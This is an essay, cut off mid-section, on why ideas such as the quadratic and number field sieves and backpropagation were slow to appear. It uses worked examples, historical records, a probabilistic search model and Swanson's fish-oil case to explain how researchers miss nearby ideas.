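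The analysis showed Pomerance that the existing methods wasted time testing every auxiliary number by trial division, only to discard nearly all of them. Morrison and Brillhart's programs had spent up to 95 percent of their computing time on trial division. In early 1981, Pomerance realised he could avoid most of this work by adapting the sieve of Eratosthenes, the ancient method of finding primes by crossing out every second number, every third number and so on.

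The trick works because the values of x² − n that a given prime divides appear at regular intervals. For n = 2041, 5 divides x² − 2041 whenever x leaves remainder 1 or 4 on division by 5. That includes 46, 49, 51 and 54, so there is no need to try dividing the values at 47, 48 or 50 by 5. A computer can list the values for a long run of x, then go through the list once for each prime and its powers, dividing only the values at the regular positions. Any value that has shrunk to 1 by the end is smooth.

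This method, the quadratic sieve, needed Kraitchik's formula, a sieve more than two thousand years old, and some school algebra about remainders. In hindsight, it looks like a very short step from Morrison and Brillhart's method, but it took eleven years.

One reason may be that it looked like a step backwards. The sieve uses Kraitchik's numbers, which Lehmer and Powers had replaced with numbers from continued fractions because those are smaller. Pomerance had trouble persuading people to try his method because many experienced factorers thought the larger numbers were too great a handicap. Joseph Gerver was the first to use it on a large number, of 47 digits, as an exercise in learning to program. In late 1982 Pomerance persuaded two researchers at Sandia Laboratories to run it on a Cray supercomputer, and their colleagues James Davis and Diane Holdridge soon began setting records. Davis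 also found a way to keep the auxiliary numbers from growing too large, by switching between several quadratic formulas. Peter Montgomery independently found a slightly better way to do this.

### What number fields add

The quadratic sieve still has to find smooth numbers with more than half as many digits as n. Wagstaff explains why ordinary whole numbers offer no easy way around this, even if one drops the requirement for squares and looks for any two smooth numbers that leave the same remainder on division by n. Two different numbers with the same remainder are at least n apart, so at least one of them has an absolute value of n/2 or more and will almost never be smooth.

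In 1988 Pollard circulated a letter that proposed a solution. He replaced one of the two whole numbers with a number from an algebraic number field, which contains the ordinary fractions and a root of some polynomial. His idea came from a 1986 paper by Don Coppersmith, Andrew Odlyzko and Schroeppel, who had used simple number fields on the discrete logarithm, a related problem in cryptography. The distance to Pollard's idea was fairly short for a reader of that paper who knew algebraic number theory, but it would have been much longer for someone who knew only the quadratic sieve.

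The ninth Fermat number, F₉ = 2⁵¹² + 1, shows how it works. Multiplying it by 8 gives 2⁵¹⁵ + 8, which is (2¹⁰³)⁵ + 8. Let f(x) = x⁵ + 8 and m = 2¹⁰³. Then f(m) is 8 × F₉, so F₉ divides it. Let α be a root of f, a number whose fifth power is −8. The fifth power of m leaves the same remainder as −8 on division by F₉. Any equation built from α and whole numbers by adding and multiplying therefore stays true for these remainders if m replaces α.

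The method then runs as follows:

1. For many pairs of whole numbers a and b, form both a − bm, an ordinary whole number, and a − bα, a number in the field.
2. Find a set of pairs for which the product of all the a − bm is a square and the product of all the a − bα is also a square. Exponent vectors and linear algebra do this, as before, but the vectors now have positions for primes in both number systems.
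3. Take the square root of each product, and replace α with m in the second one. The results are two whole numbers whose squares leave the same remainder on division by F₉.
4. Finish with a greatest common divisor, as for 2041.

This method improves on the quadratic sieve because the numbers it needs to be smooth are smaller. Whether a − bα is smooth depends on its norm, an ordinary whole number associated with it, which here is a⁵ + 8b⁵. If a and b are both below a million, the norm has at most 31 digits and a − bm at most 38. The quadratic sieve would have needed smooth numbers of more than 74 digits, because 148 digits of F₉ remained to be factored after dividing out a small factor that was already known. Two numbers of the smaller sizes are both smooth far more often than one number of more than 74 digits is.

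Pollard tested his method on the seventh Fermat number, which Morrison and Brillhart had already factored. The method seemed to apply only to numbers very close to a power, so Pomerance was "not too keen" on it at first. Hendrik Lenstra took it seriously and improved some details. With his brother Arjen and Mark Manasse, he factored a series of such numbers, ending with the ninth Fermat number in the spring of 1990.

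### From special numbers to any number

In the summer of 1989, on a flight to a conference in Vancouver, Pomerance estimated how fast Pollard's method would be if someone could make it work for every number. The estimate astounded him and gave people a reason to deal with the many technical difficulties. He gives most of the credit for solving them to Joe Buhler, Lenstra and others.

The first difficulty was to find a polynomial for a number with no special form. The simple solution was to choose m first, write n in base m, and use the digits as coefficients. For a polynomial of degree 3, m is the cube root of n, rounded down. For 2041 this is 12, and 2041 = 12³ + 2 × 12² + 2 × 12 + 1, so the polynomial is x³ + 2x² + 2x + 1. This one happens to factor as (x + 1)(x² + x + 1), and substituting x = 12 gives 2041 = 13 × 157 without sieving. Almost no polynomials can be factored in this way, so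 the sieve is normally still needed.

The other difficulties required specialist knowledge. In a number field, a number's norm can be a square even if the number isn't. For example, in the system that adds i, the square root of −1, to the whole numbers, 2 + i and 2 − i both have norm 5. Their product, 5, has norm 25, which is a square, but 5 is not a square in that system. Buhler, Lenstra and Pomerance avoided this problem by giving each prime its own position in the exponent vector, even when several primes have the same norm.

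Even that doesn't guarantee a square. Among ordinary whole numbers, −9 has an even number of factors of 3 but isn't a square because it is negative. Number fields have further obstructions like this, and factorisation into primes may not even be unique. Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA, found a way to use remainders to deal with all these obstructions at once. Squares leave only certain remainders on division by a given prime. On division by 7 they leave 0, 1, 2 or 4, while −9 leaves 5, so it cannot be a square. One test isn't enough, because on division by 5, −9 leaves 1, as some squares do. Adleman proposed choosing several such tests at random and adding their results to the exponent vectors. A product that passes all of them is very probably a square.

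Pomerance calls this idea "simple and ingenious". Only someone who understood the obstructions could have seen what the tests were for, but for such a person the step was short. By 1990 the group had a complete method. Adleman himself, like most others at the time, still considered the general version purely speculative.

### What the new method gained

Let log mean the natural logarithm. The estimated number of steps needed to factor n is about

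- exp((log n)^(1/2) × (log log n)^(1/2)) for the quadratic sieve, and
- exp(1.923 × (log n)^(1/3) × (log log n)^(2/3)) for the general number field sieve.

The important change is that the power of log n falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Since log n is proportional to the number of digits, the work grows much more slowly as numbers get longer. The quadratic sieve had only removed a factor of √2 from the exponent in the continued-fraction method, and even that helped double the length of the numbers people could factor.

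The two formulas give the same number of steps at about 125 digits. At 200 digits the quadratic sieve needs about 30 times as many steps as the number field sieve, at 260 digits about 400 times as many, and at 617 digits, the length of a standard 2048-bit RSA key, about 800 million times as many. These figures are rough because both formulas leave out smaller terms. But the crossover agrees with experience. In 1996 Pomerance reported general agreement that the quadratic sieve was better below 100 digits and the number field sieve better above 130.

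The records show the change of method:

| Date | Number factored | Digits | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | Seventh Fermat number | 39 | Continued fractions |
| April 1994 | RSA-129 | 129 | Quadratic sieve |
| April 1996 | RSA-130 | 130 | General number field sieve |
| December 2009 | RSA-768 | 232 | General number field sieve |
| February 2020 | RSA-250 | 250 | General number field sieve |
| September 2026 | RSA-260 | 260 | General number field sieve |

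Factoring RSA-130 with the number field sieve took about 15 percent of the computer time that the quadratic sieve would have needed. Factoring RSA-250 took the equivalent of one processor core running for 2,700 years, according to *New record set for cryptographic challenge* (2020). Eric Lu, of the company Cognition, factored RSA-260 in about two weeks on graphics processors, at an estimated cost of $414,000. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), AI coding agents helped him write and tune the software, but the algorithm was not new. The table of exponents had four rows for 2041 and about 656 million for RSA-260.

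An even larger number may have been factored in the same month. NDTV Profit's *Has AI Lab Cracked 2048-Bit RSA Encryption?* (2026) reports that Steve Weis, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, showed that its model Claude could factor RSA-896, which has 270 digits. The method is still far from breaking the keys in common use. Cook estimates in *New RSA number factored* that breaking a 2048-bit key would take roughly ten billion times as much effort as factoring RSA-260.

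### A test at every stage

Anyone can check a claimed factor by dividing, so mathematicians could test an idea by using it to factor a number, without first proving that it would always work. This gave them an intermediate check, a test of a partial result, at every stage. Morrison and Brillhart's method factored a 39-digit number before anyone thought of speeding it up with a sieve. Pollard's idea worked on a few special numbers before anyone knew how to extend it to the rest. Nobody had to foresee every step from Fermat to the number field sieve, or even from the quadratic sieve to Adleman's tests.

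These checks could be misleading because they measured only what a method could do at the time. Lehmer and Powers correctly judged their idea impractical for hand calculation, but it became the basis of the best method of the 1970s. The quadratic sieve and the general number field sieve both began as estimates of running time, made before anyone had tested the methods on a large number. Pomerance considers himself lucky that the estimate for the quadratic sieve led to a competitive method, because most algorithms that people invent this way turn out to be too awkward to use.

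The running times are still unproven because they depend on the assumption that the auxiliary numbers are smooth as often as random numbers of the same size, which seems to be true in practice. For many years, the best proven running time was one with log n to the power 1/2, which Lenstra and Pomerance proved in 1992 for a different algorithm. Exame's *Sem ajuda humana, IA do Google pode ter batido marca matemática* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Google released a paper containing a claimed proof, by its AI system Cogentic, of a running time with the power 1/3. Other mathematicians have yet to confirm the proof. When the paper was released, people had already been using the number field sieve to factor record numbers for thirty years.

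## Why did backpropagation take so long to arrive?

Backpropagation, the standard method for training neural networks, needs only calculus that many people learn at school, whereas the last steps to the number field sieve needed specialists in algebraic number theory. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting numerical settings called weights. For each example, backpropagation calculates how the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly.

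### One weight, worked through

In a network with one input, one hidden unit and one output, the hidden unit sits between the input and the output, so the examples don't specify what its value should be.

Suppose the input is 2 and the first weight is 0.5, so their product is 1. The hidden unit applies the sigmoid (1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)), a smooth S-shaped function that turns 1 into 0.731. The second weight is 2, so the output is 1.462. The correct output is 2, so the network's output is 0.538 too low. The error, defined as half the square of that difference, is 0.145.

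To improve the first weight, one has to know how it affects the error. It does so only through the hidden unit and then the output. The chain rule, which Gottfried Leibniz wrote down in 1676, says to multiply the rates of change along such a chain. Backpropagation does this starting from the error:

1. The error changes with the output at a rate equal to the output minus the correct answer, which is −0.538.
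2. The output changes twice as fast as the hidden unit's value, because the second weight is 2. Multiplying gives −1.076.
3. The slope of the sigmoid at this point is 0.731 × (1 − 0.731), or 0.197. Multiplying gives −0.212.
4. The hidden unit's input changes twice as fast as the first weight, because the network's input is 2. Multiplying gives −0.42.

The result is negative, so raising the weight lowers the error. Raising it by half of 0.42 takes it from 0.5 to 0.71. The output then rises from 1.46 to 1.61, and the error falls by about half, to 0.075. Repeating such small corrections is called gradient descent.

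In a larger network, the backward pass reuses intermediate results for every weight further back, so a single pass computes the derivatives for all the weights. The crude alternative is to run the network once, then again after nudging each weight separately. For NETtalk, a 1980s network with 18,629 weights that learned to read English aloud, that would take 18,630 runs per example. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, explains that the backward pass takes only a small multiple of the computation of one run, however many weights there are.

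### Counting the years

In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* (2008), Yudkowsky wrote that if he hadn't known the history, he would have guessed it took "a couple of hours" to get from perceptrons to backpropagation, with a lower bound of five minutes and an upper bound of three days. He put the real figure at seventeen years, and took this as evidence that mathematical progress is slow even when the result looks obvious afterwards.

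The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early learning machine, in 1957. Each of its units multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A single unit cannot compute "exclusive or", or XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute XOR with weights a and b and threshold c, the unit must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so c is at least 0. It must output 1 for either input alone, so a and b are both greater than c. Because c is not negative, a + b is then also greater than c, and the unit wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

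A hidden layer solves the problem. One hidden unit detects that at least one input is 1, another detects that both are, and the output unit turns on when the first is active and the second is not. Rosenblatt and others were building two-layer networks by the early 1960s, but they had no good way to train both layers.

Yudkowsky's seventeen years end in 1974, when Paul Werbos completed a doctoral thesis at Harvard that used backpropagation. Other end dates are just as defensible:

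| Year | Who | Working on | What they had |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | Henry Kelley, Arthur Bryson | Control problems such as flight paths | A way to pass derivatives back from one stage to the previous one |
| 1967 | Shun-ichi Amari | Pattern classification | Gradient descent for networks with several layers, but a less efficient version |
| 1970 | Seppo Linnainmaa | Rounding errors | The general, efficient method, with computer code |
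| 1974 | Werbos | Political forecasting | The method, applied to a statistical model |
| 1982 | Werbos | Sensitivity analysis | A published proposal to use it for neural networks |
| 1986 | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton, Ronald Williams | Neural networks | Experiments in which hidden units learned useful features |

*Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (Schmidhuber, 2022) is the source for many of these dates. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, has a stake in the argument over credit because he claims that his own group's work has been overlooked too. But the publication dates are easy to check, and Hinton agrees with him on the main point. In a comment reported by Synced (2020), Hinton wrote that press reports crediting him with inventing backpropagation were "completely wrong".

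Depending on the end date, then, the delay was anything from three years to twenty-nine.

### The same step in other fields

Control theorists study how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, towards a goal at the lowest cost. The position at each moment depends on the position and the steering a moment earlier. To find how a small change in steering would affect the final cost, one can start at the end of the flight and work backwards. This is very nearly backpropagation, with thely layers of a network in place of the moments and its weights in place of the steering. In *backstory of backpropagation*, a history based largely on later interviews, Liu concludes that a slight generalisation of a method widely known to control theorists in the 1950s would have been enough to produce backpropagation.

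The generalisation did matter. According to Schmidhuber, the systems of the early 1960s passed derivatives back through ordinary matrix calculations between neighbouring stages. They did not handle direct links that skipped a stage, or reduce the computation when most of the possible links were missing.

Linnainmaa was a student in Helsinki when he thought of working backwards through a calculation. He told Griewank that the idea came to him on a sunny afternoon in a Copenhagen park in 1970. A computer rounds off the result of each operation, and he wanted to know how much each small rounding error would affect the final answer. Working backwards gave him all of these effects at once. The same procedure can find how much each weight in a neural network affects the network's error, but Linnainmaa wasn't trying to train anything. He had studied optimisation at university, and it hadn't particularly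 interested him. His thesis was in Finnish, he published some of its results in English only in 1976, and he did not promote the method as an efficient way to calculate gradients.

Griewank lists several other people who found the method while working on their own problems. In the 1960s, Gary Hachtel and colleagues used it to optimise electronic circuits. Ostrowski used it in models of chemical processes, and Bert Speelpenning reached it in 1980 while trying to generate efficient computer code. Griewank himself rediscovered it in the summer of 1987, a year after the paper by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams was published. A colleague had challenged him to find a function whose gradient could not be calculated with about as little computation as the function itself.

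Much of the delay was therefore in moving the idea between fields. A neural network researcher in 1970 could have found backpropagation in a thesis on rounding errors, but only if they read Finnish and had a reason to look there for a training method.

Werbos did want to train networks, but he still had trouble getting backpropagation to the people who needed it. In 1988, he dated his version to between 1968 and 1974. He recalled in an interview that it began as an attempt to turn Freud's notion of psychic energy into mathematics. His thesis committee at first doubted that the method would work, and later told him it was "too trivial and simple" for a Harvard doctorate. He was allowed to graduate after using it to fit a model of nationalism and political assimilation. A 1978 paper mentioned the method but left out the appendix explaining it, for lack of space.

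*Applications of advances in nonlinear sensitivity analysis* (Werbos, 1982) finally connected backpropagation to neural networks in print. Its abstract listed "artificial intelligence and neuron modelling" after several other uses. Readers who wanted the derivations had to request them from an office at the US Department of Energy.

### What neural network researchers lacked

Rosenblatt and his contemporaries had most of the pieces. Rosenblatt's 1962 book includes a "back-propagating error-correction procedure", which uses rules of thumb to work out what the hidden units should have done. He also discusses units with continuous outputs. According to Liu, however, he never used gradient descent. Bernard Widrow and Marcian Hoff, engineers working on a similar machine at the time, did use it, but only on a single unit. They then spent years trying other ways to train two layers.

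Their obstacle was the threshold. Suppose the hidden unit in the worked example outputs 1 whenever its input is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise. It outputs 1 whether the first weight is 0.5 or 0.71, so the small correction has no effect on the error. The slope in step 3 is zero, so every product after it is also zero. Backpropagation needs a unit whose output changes slightly when its input does.

Replacing the threshold with a smooth curve is mathematically simple, but the threshold came from biology. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had based their influential 1943 model of the brain on the "all-or-none" firing of nerve cells, and researchers took it for granted that a neuron either fires or doesn't. Werbos said that he took his idea to Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, along with recordings of nerve cells firing in bursts of varying strength. He argued that the strength of a burst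 could be a continuous quantity. By his account, Minsky replied that "everybody knows a neuron is a 1-0 spike generator" and that nobody would believe two non-biologists who denied it.

This step was therefore short but hard, because it meant giving up a belief that nearly everyone in the field shared. Widrow later said that he and Hoff would have given their "eye teeth" for something like backpropagation, and that nobody knew about smooth units at the time. Rosenblatt's book suggests that the second claim isn't quite right. Liu is still puzzled that none of these researchers found the method, and his top guess is bad luck, ahead of the biological model.

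A lack of computing power explains backpropagation's late success better than its late invention. In one of the best-known demonstrations from the 1980s, a small network learned XOR in 2,232 repetitions, or about 220,000 arithmetic operations at a generous hundred per repetition. The IBM 704, on which Rosenblatt simulated a perceptron in 1958, could do roughly 10,000 operations a second, so it would have finished within minutes. But NETtalk, which had more than 18,000 weights, would have taken the same machine something like ten seconds per example, over many thousands of examples. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985.

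Cheap computing mattered because people who already had the formula did not believe it would work. Rumelhart, a psychologist, worked it out in 1982 by extending Widrow and Hoff's rule for a single unit. He treated the units as if they were linear, calculated the corrections, and then added the sigmoids. He told Hinton, who said it wouldn't work. Hinton first objected that hidden units that start out identical would stay identical, but random starting weights prevent this. He also expected the method to get stuck at settings that no small change could improve, even though much better settings existed.

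Hinton preferred his own method, the Boltzmann machine, and spent more than a year trying to make it work well. When he finally asked his ten students for a volunteer to program backpropagation, they all refused, so he did it himself in a weekend. When he looked at the weights, he first thought the program had failed, but then he saw that the error was zero.

Mathematicians could check whether a factoring method had worked on a given number by dividing, but no such check on paper could settle whether backpropagation worked. Nobody could prove that it would avoid bad weight settings, so someone had to run it on enough problems to show that it usually did well. That took a computer and a person willing to spend time on an unfashionable idea.

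### Did *Perceptrons* hold the field back?

In 1969, Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of what these machines can and cannot do. In the popular story, their proof about XOR convinced people that neural networks were hopeless, and research stopped for a decade. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay repeats this story. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) still gives scientific rivalry as a key reason the perceptron took nearly half a century to fulfil its promise.

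*Perceptrons* cannot explain most of Yudkowsky's seventeen years, because twelve of them had passed when it came out. Rosenblatt, Widrow and Hoff had all tried and failed to train two layers before then. Research also continued in some places after the book appeared. Schmidhuber points out that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa, working in Ukraine, had published a method for training networks with many layers in 1965, and that their approach had reached eight layers by 1971. It added and trained one layer at a time, so it wasn't backpropagation, but it did what many readers of *Perceptrons* thought impossible.

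In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) responded to the charge by admitting that "there was some hostility" behind the research, and that he and Minsky thought neural networks were wasting money and effort. But he said that more than half of the book consists of "pro-perceptron" findings. The aim was to learn which tasks suit such a machine. A small perceptron can tell triangles from squares, for example, but only a very large one can tell whether a figure is all in one piece. Papert blamed the culture of AI for turning these results into a verdict on all neural networks. The book's contents partly support him. According to Liu's *reading perceptron book*, the first eleven chapters are about what perceptrons can represent, and only two are about learning.

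*Perceptrons* could still have discouraged people who thought it proved more than it did. Minsky was one of the few people in a position to help Werbos in the early 1970s, and he declined. Besides having doubts about the biology, he said in a later interview that backpropagation was "certainly trivial", needed about 100,000 repetitions and couldn't learn anything difficult. He was wrong about the difficult problems, though his complaint about speed was fair. The book also helped, because reading it left Rumelhart asking how to train a network with more than one layer.

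The most plausible effect of *Perceptrons* is that fewer people looked for an answer in the 1970s. Nobody has measured the size of this effect or separated it from the discouragement researchers already felt.

### Would it have seemed obvious at the time?

A more basic problem with Yudkowsky's guess of a couple of hours is that he already knew the answer when he made it. Because of hindsight bias, people tend to judge an outcome or idea more obvious after learning it than they would have before.

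The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes, and asked how likely each had been. He didn't tell one group how the war ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different outcome had happened. People who didn't know the ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 percent on average, while those who were told it had happened gave it 57 percent. For a Gurkha victory, the figures were 21 and 38 percent.

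In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the reported outcome as more likely than people who didn't know it did. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues repeated this experiment with 890 participants and found the same bias, with an average effect of about 0.6 standard deviations.

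The second experiment is more damaging to Yudkowsky, because he was trying to do exactly what its participants could not. He did allow that backpropagation may be less obvious to someone who doesn't already think of gradient descent as a standard tool. The worked example at the start of this section has the same flaw. It starts with a smooth hidden unit and a numerical error, and the task is to find the effect of one weight. The chain rule is the natural thing to try once the problem is posed that way, but Rosenblatt had to work out how to pose it himself.

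Fischhoff's participants judged the probability of historical events, though, not how long it would take to have an idea. His results don't show how much to add to an estimate of two hours. They also don't show whether hindsight bias alone could account for a gap as large as the one between three days and seventeen years, which differ by a factor of about 2,000.

Evidence from people who didn't know the answer is more reliable. According to Schmidhuber's *Who invented backpropagation?* (2014), Linnainmaa, Werbos, Rumelhart and Griewank each found the method independently, and Parker and LeCun had versions by 1985. So many independent discoveries are good evidence that people who started from a smooth function and wanted its derivatives could find the method, though they don't show that everyone who worked on perceptrons could. Widrow and Hoff were capable engineers who tried for years and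 did not find it.

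## Why do researchers miss ideas that are close by?

Wei Dai asked how people could build something like the number field sieve and still overlook an argument one step away. A reader of *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems* replied that there are far more possible next steps than specialists to try them. Most steps are hard, and nobody knows a reliable way to pick out the few that are simple and useful. So specialists choose a rough direction and try steps in it more or less at random, moving forward when a step is within their ability and otherwise going back to try another.

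On this account, researchers can miss an easy step for decades because nobody happened to look there. The reader thought finding low-hanging fruit is "often harder than picking some high-hanging one".

The reply also explains why successful research looks so difficult afterwards. Suppose steps come in ten grades of difficulty, with one step in the easiest grade and twice as many in each grade as in the one before. A specialist who can manage the first eight grades has 255 steps within reach, of which 128 are in the eighth grade and only one is in the first. If she picks among them at random, most of her steps will be hard, even though she never looked for hard ones.

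### More steps than attempts

Let b be the branching factor, the number of different next steps that researchers could try from what they know now. Suppose they make m attempts, each picking one of the b steps at random. An attempt misses any given step with probability 1 − 1/b, so all m attempts miss it with probability (1 − 1/b)^m. This probability, about e^(−m/b) for large b, is also the average share of steps that nobody tries.

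With 10,000 possible steps and 5,000 attempts, about 61 percent of the steps stay untried. More than 1,000 of the attempts go to waste, because they repeat a step that someone else has already tried. If researchers could coordinate perfectly and never repeat each other, they would do better:

| Attempts at 10,000 steps | Untried, if people choose at random | Untried, if nobody repeats a step |
|---|---|---|
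| 1,000 | 90% | 90% |
| 5,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 0% |
| 30,000 | 5% | 0% |

Distance still matters in this model. If a person who tries a step succeeds with probability p, the chance that nobody has found it becomes e^(−pm/b). After 5,000 attempts, the chance that someone has found a given step is 39 percent if trying it always works, and 5 percent if trying it works one time in ten. So researchers tend to find easy steps first, but they can find many hard ones while most of the easy ones are still undiscovered.

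A larger field doesn't necessarily leave a smaller share of possible steps untried. That share depends only on the ratio of attempts (m) to possible steps (b), and every new result adds more possible steps. If attempts and possible steps both double, the untried share stays the same.

### What a check is worth

The formula covers single steps. Success on a chain of steps depends most on whether researchers can tell that they are on the right path before they reach the end.

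Suppose an idea is five steps away, with 100 options at each step and only one right sequence. Someone who can test only the finished chain faces 100⁵, or 10 billion, possible sequences. If an intermediate check shows after each step whether it was right, she needs at most 100 trials per step, or 500 in all. Even a single check partway makes an enormous difference:

| Checks | Most trials needed | Time at one trial a day |
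|---|---|---|
| Only at the end | 10,000,000,000 | 27 million years |
| After the third step and at the end | 1,010,000 | 2,800 years |
| After every step | 500 | 16 months |

An idea that is only one step away can still be hard to find if it is one of 10,000 options and nothing marks it out. Trying them all at one a day would take 27 years, twenty times as long as the five-step chain with checks. The search may take even longer if researchers don't recognise the right idea when they have it. If they choose at random and only one in ten of those who hit on the right step sees that it matters, they will need 100,000 attempts on average.

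These numbers are invented, and different ones could make the near idea easier to reach. But the example shows that a far idea with checks can be easier to reach than a near one without them. The sieve had such checks at every stage.

kh, in *kh's Shortform*, makes a similar argument with a picture of water running downhill. Each thing that has to be right about an idea is a separate direction in a landscape, and the finished idea is a crater. The crater's drainage basin is all the places from which water would flow into it. kh expects that an isolated crater has an exponentially smaller basin than one with a valley leading down to it, where the valley stands for getting half of the details right. A series of valleys, each fixing slightly more than the last, would make the basin exponentially larger again. kh offers this as a guess about what a precise version would show, and suspects that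 in practice people develop nearly everything one very small piece at a time.

If kh is right, people will be bad at finding ideas that need two changes at once when neither change helps alone, even if both are easy. Backpropagation was such an idea for the people who worked on perceptrons, because training a hidden layer required both gradient descent and smooth units. With 100 options for each change, someone who could check the changes separately would need at most 200 trials, while someone who had to get both right together might need 10,000.

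Checks also help less when they make mistakes. In the five-step example, suppose the check always passes the right option but also passes one wrong option in a hundred. A researcher who follows up everything that passes will need about 1,500 trials instead of 500. If the check passes one wrong option in ten, each false lead produces about ten more at the next step, and the total rises to about 1.2 million. A field can therefore have plenty of tests and still make slow progress if too many bad ideas pass them.

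### Where the model fails

Outside a formal system, nobody can count the possible next steps, so anyone using the formula can choose any value for b. A large enough b would fit any long delay, so the formula alone cannot show that a delay happened because researchers had too many options.

The assumption that people choose at random is also wrong, and their chance of finding the right step can be higher or lower than it implies. Experts rule out most steps without trying them because they know the constraints a solution has to satisfy. If they can dismiss 99 percent of the 10,000 steps and the right one is among the remaining 100, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly reach it. But they sometimes dismiss the right one, as experienced factorers did with the quadratic sieve and perceptron researchers did with smooth units.

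Random search also makes repeated discovery rare. With 5,000 attempts at 10,000 equally likely steps, only about 18 steps would get four or more attempts. At least four people found backpropagation independently. A simpler explanation than chance is that they started from places where it was a natural thing to try. For someone tracing rounding errors through a calculation, as Linnainmaa was, the method was one of a few sensible options. Backpropagation could still be one of the 18, since an idea that many people find is more likely to become famous and to be used as an example.

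In the model, an idea also counts as found once one person has tried it successfully. But a field can miss an idea that is already in print. Seelhoff published the central idea of modern factoring in 1886, and most mathematicians ignored it.

The reply to Dai is therefore right that with so many ideas close by, people will miss some, but it doesn't explain why they miss those ideas rather than others. Three other accounts do, and each makes a different prediction about which nearby ideas people will miss.

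### The premises are in different places

Researchers may miss an idea that follows in one step from two facts because no one person knows both. If this is the main reason ideas are found late, the missed ideas should combine facts from two fields, and anyone who reads in both fields should find them quickly.

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, found an example in medicine. People with Raynaud's disease have attacks, usually in the cold, in which the small blood vessels in their fingers and toes narrow and cut off the blood supply. Papers on the disease reported that patients' blood tends to be unusually thick, that their platelets (the cells that form clots) stick together too easily, and that their vessels constrict too much. Papers on nutrition reported that fish oil makes blood less thick, makes platelets less sticky and relaxes blood vessels. In *Fish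 Oil, Raynaud's Syndrome, and Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (1986), Swanson combined these findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

The inference is a single step, and a student could follow it. Both sets of papers, a few dozen in each, were in medical libraries, but papers in one set hardly ever cited papers in the other. Swanson called this kind of unnoticed connection "undiscovered public knowledge". Two years later he repeated the exercise with migraine and magnesium, and found eleven neglected indirect connections.

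DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah tested the treatment in *Fish-Oil Dietary Supplementation in Patients with Raynaud's Phenomenon* (1989). They gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil for twelve weeks, without telling them which, and exposed them to cold to see whether they would have an attack. Among patients with primary Raynaud's (not caused by another disease), five of the eleven who took fish oil no longer had an attack when tested at one of the later visits, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients whose Raynaud's came from another disease did not benefit. The results are encouraging for Swanson's hypothesis, but the groups were so small that a different result in one or two patients would have changed the comparison substantially.

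Swanson's example shows that researchers can miss a nearby idea because its premises are scattered. Connecting those premises is still hard. A library of 10,000 papers contains about 50 million pairs, and someone who considered one pair a minute without sleeping would need 95 years to get through them. Almost all the pairs would be useless. Swanson had to notice that these two subjects were worth comparing, which is again a search among many options with little to guide it.

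Scattered premises also can't explain every case, because a person sometimes misses an idea despite knowing all of its premises. In the discussion of Dai's post, another reader recalled an example from the researcher Anders Sandberg, who has written about alien civilisations. The economist Robin Hanson and colleagues had proposed the "grabby aliens" model, in which some civilisations expand so fast that they fill much of the universe and prevent later ones from arising. Sandberg reportedly said that he had already had every piece of the model but had not thought of the obvious way to combine them.

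### Researchers crowd into the same places

Researchers might also not pursue nearby ideas because their colleagues, employers and funders care about something else. If so, the missed ideas should cluster around unfashionable subjects, and adding researchers should help little if they choose the same popular subjects.

The most direct evidence is from biomedical chemistry. In *Choosing Experiments to Accelerate Collective Discovery* (2015), Rzhetsky, Foster and colleagues represented knowledge of chemicals as a network, with a line between two chemicals if a publication reports a relationship between them. Choosing a research problem then means choosing two chemicals and looking for a link. The number of lines on the shortest path between two chemicals, before anyone links them directly, is a rough measure of the distance between them. The number of lines that already lead to a chemical indicates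 how important scientists consider it.

Rzhetsky and colleagues used 30 years of papers and patents, numbering in the millions, to infer how scientists choose what to study. They found that scientists mostly build up knowledge around chemicals that are already important, and that their choices became more conservative over time. They then simulated thousands of alternative strategies on a sample of the network of chemicals. The strategy scientists follow is efficient when a network is new, and it suits people whose careers depend on publishing steadily, but other strategies find links much more efficiently in a mature network. Discovery would be substantially faster if scientists took more risks and published experiments that failed.

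The search model helps explain why publishing failed experiments would matter more in a mature field. After researchers make 1,000 attempts at 10,000 possible steps, the share left untried is almost the same whether they choose at random or coordinate perfectly. After 10,000 attempts, random choice leaves 37 percent untried, while perfect coordination leaves none. Scientists who don't know which experiments have failed keep repeating them, and they waste more effort this way as the field matures.

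Popularity can have an even larger effect. Suppose that 90 percent of 5,000 attempts go to the most popular tenth of the 10,000 steps. Researchers will then try about 99 percent of the popular steps but only about 5 percent of the rest. That leaves 85 percent of all steps untried, compared with 61 percent if all steps were equally popular. If the number of attempts doubles and the split stays the same, researchers still miss 89 percent of the unpopular steps, many of which could be easy.

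The network study partly supports the view that distance determines what researchers discover, since a conservative strategy favours pairs of chemicals that are already close. But scientists also prefer chemicals that are already popular, so they may take longer to find an easy link between two obscure chemicals than a harder one that involves a famous protein.

The study has limits as evidence about ideas in general. It counts each link equally as a discovery, although a few links matter far more than the rest, so a strategy that finds the most links may not find the most valuable ones. A laboratory can also test a relationship between two chemicals, which usually isn't possible for an argument about strategy.

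### Nobody had a reason to look

People can also miss a nearby idea because they aren't trying to do anything that requires it. This predicts that someone will find the idea soon after a problem makes it useful, and that several people may find it at about the same time.

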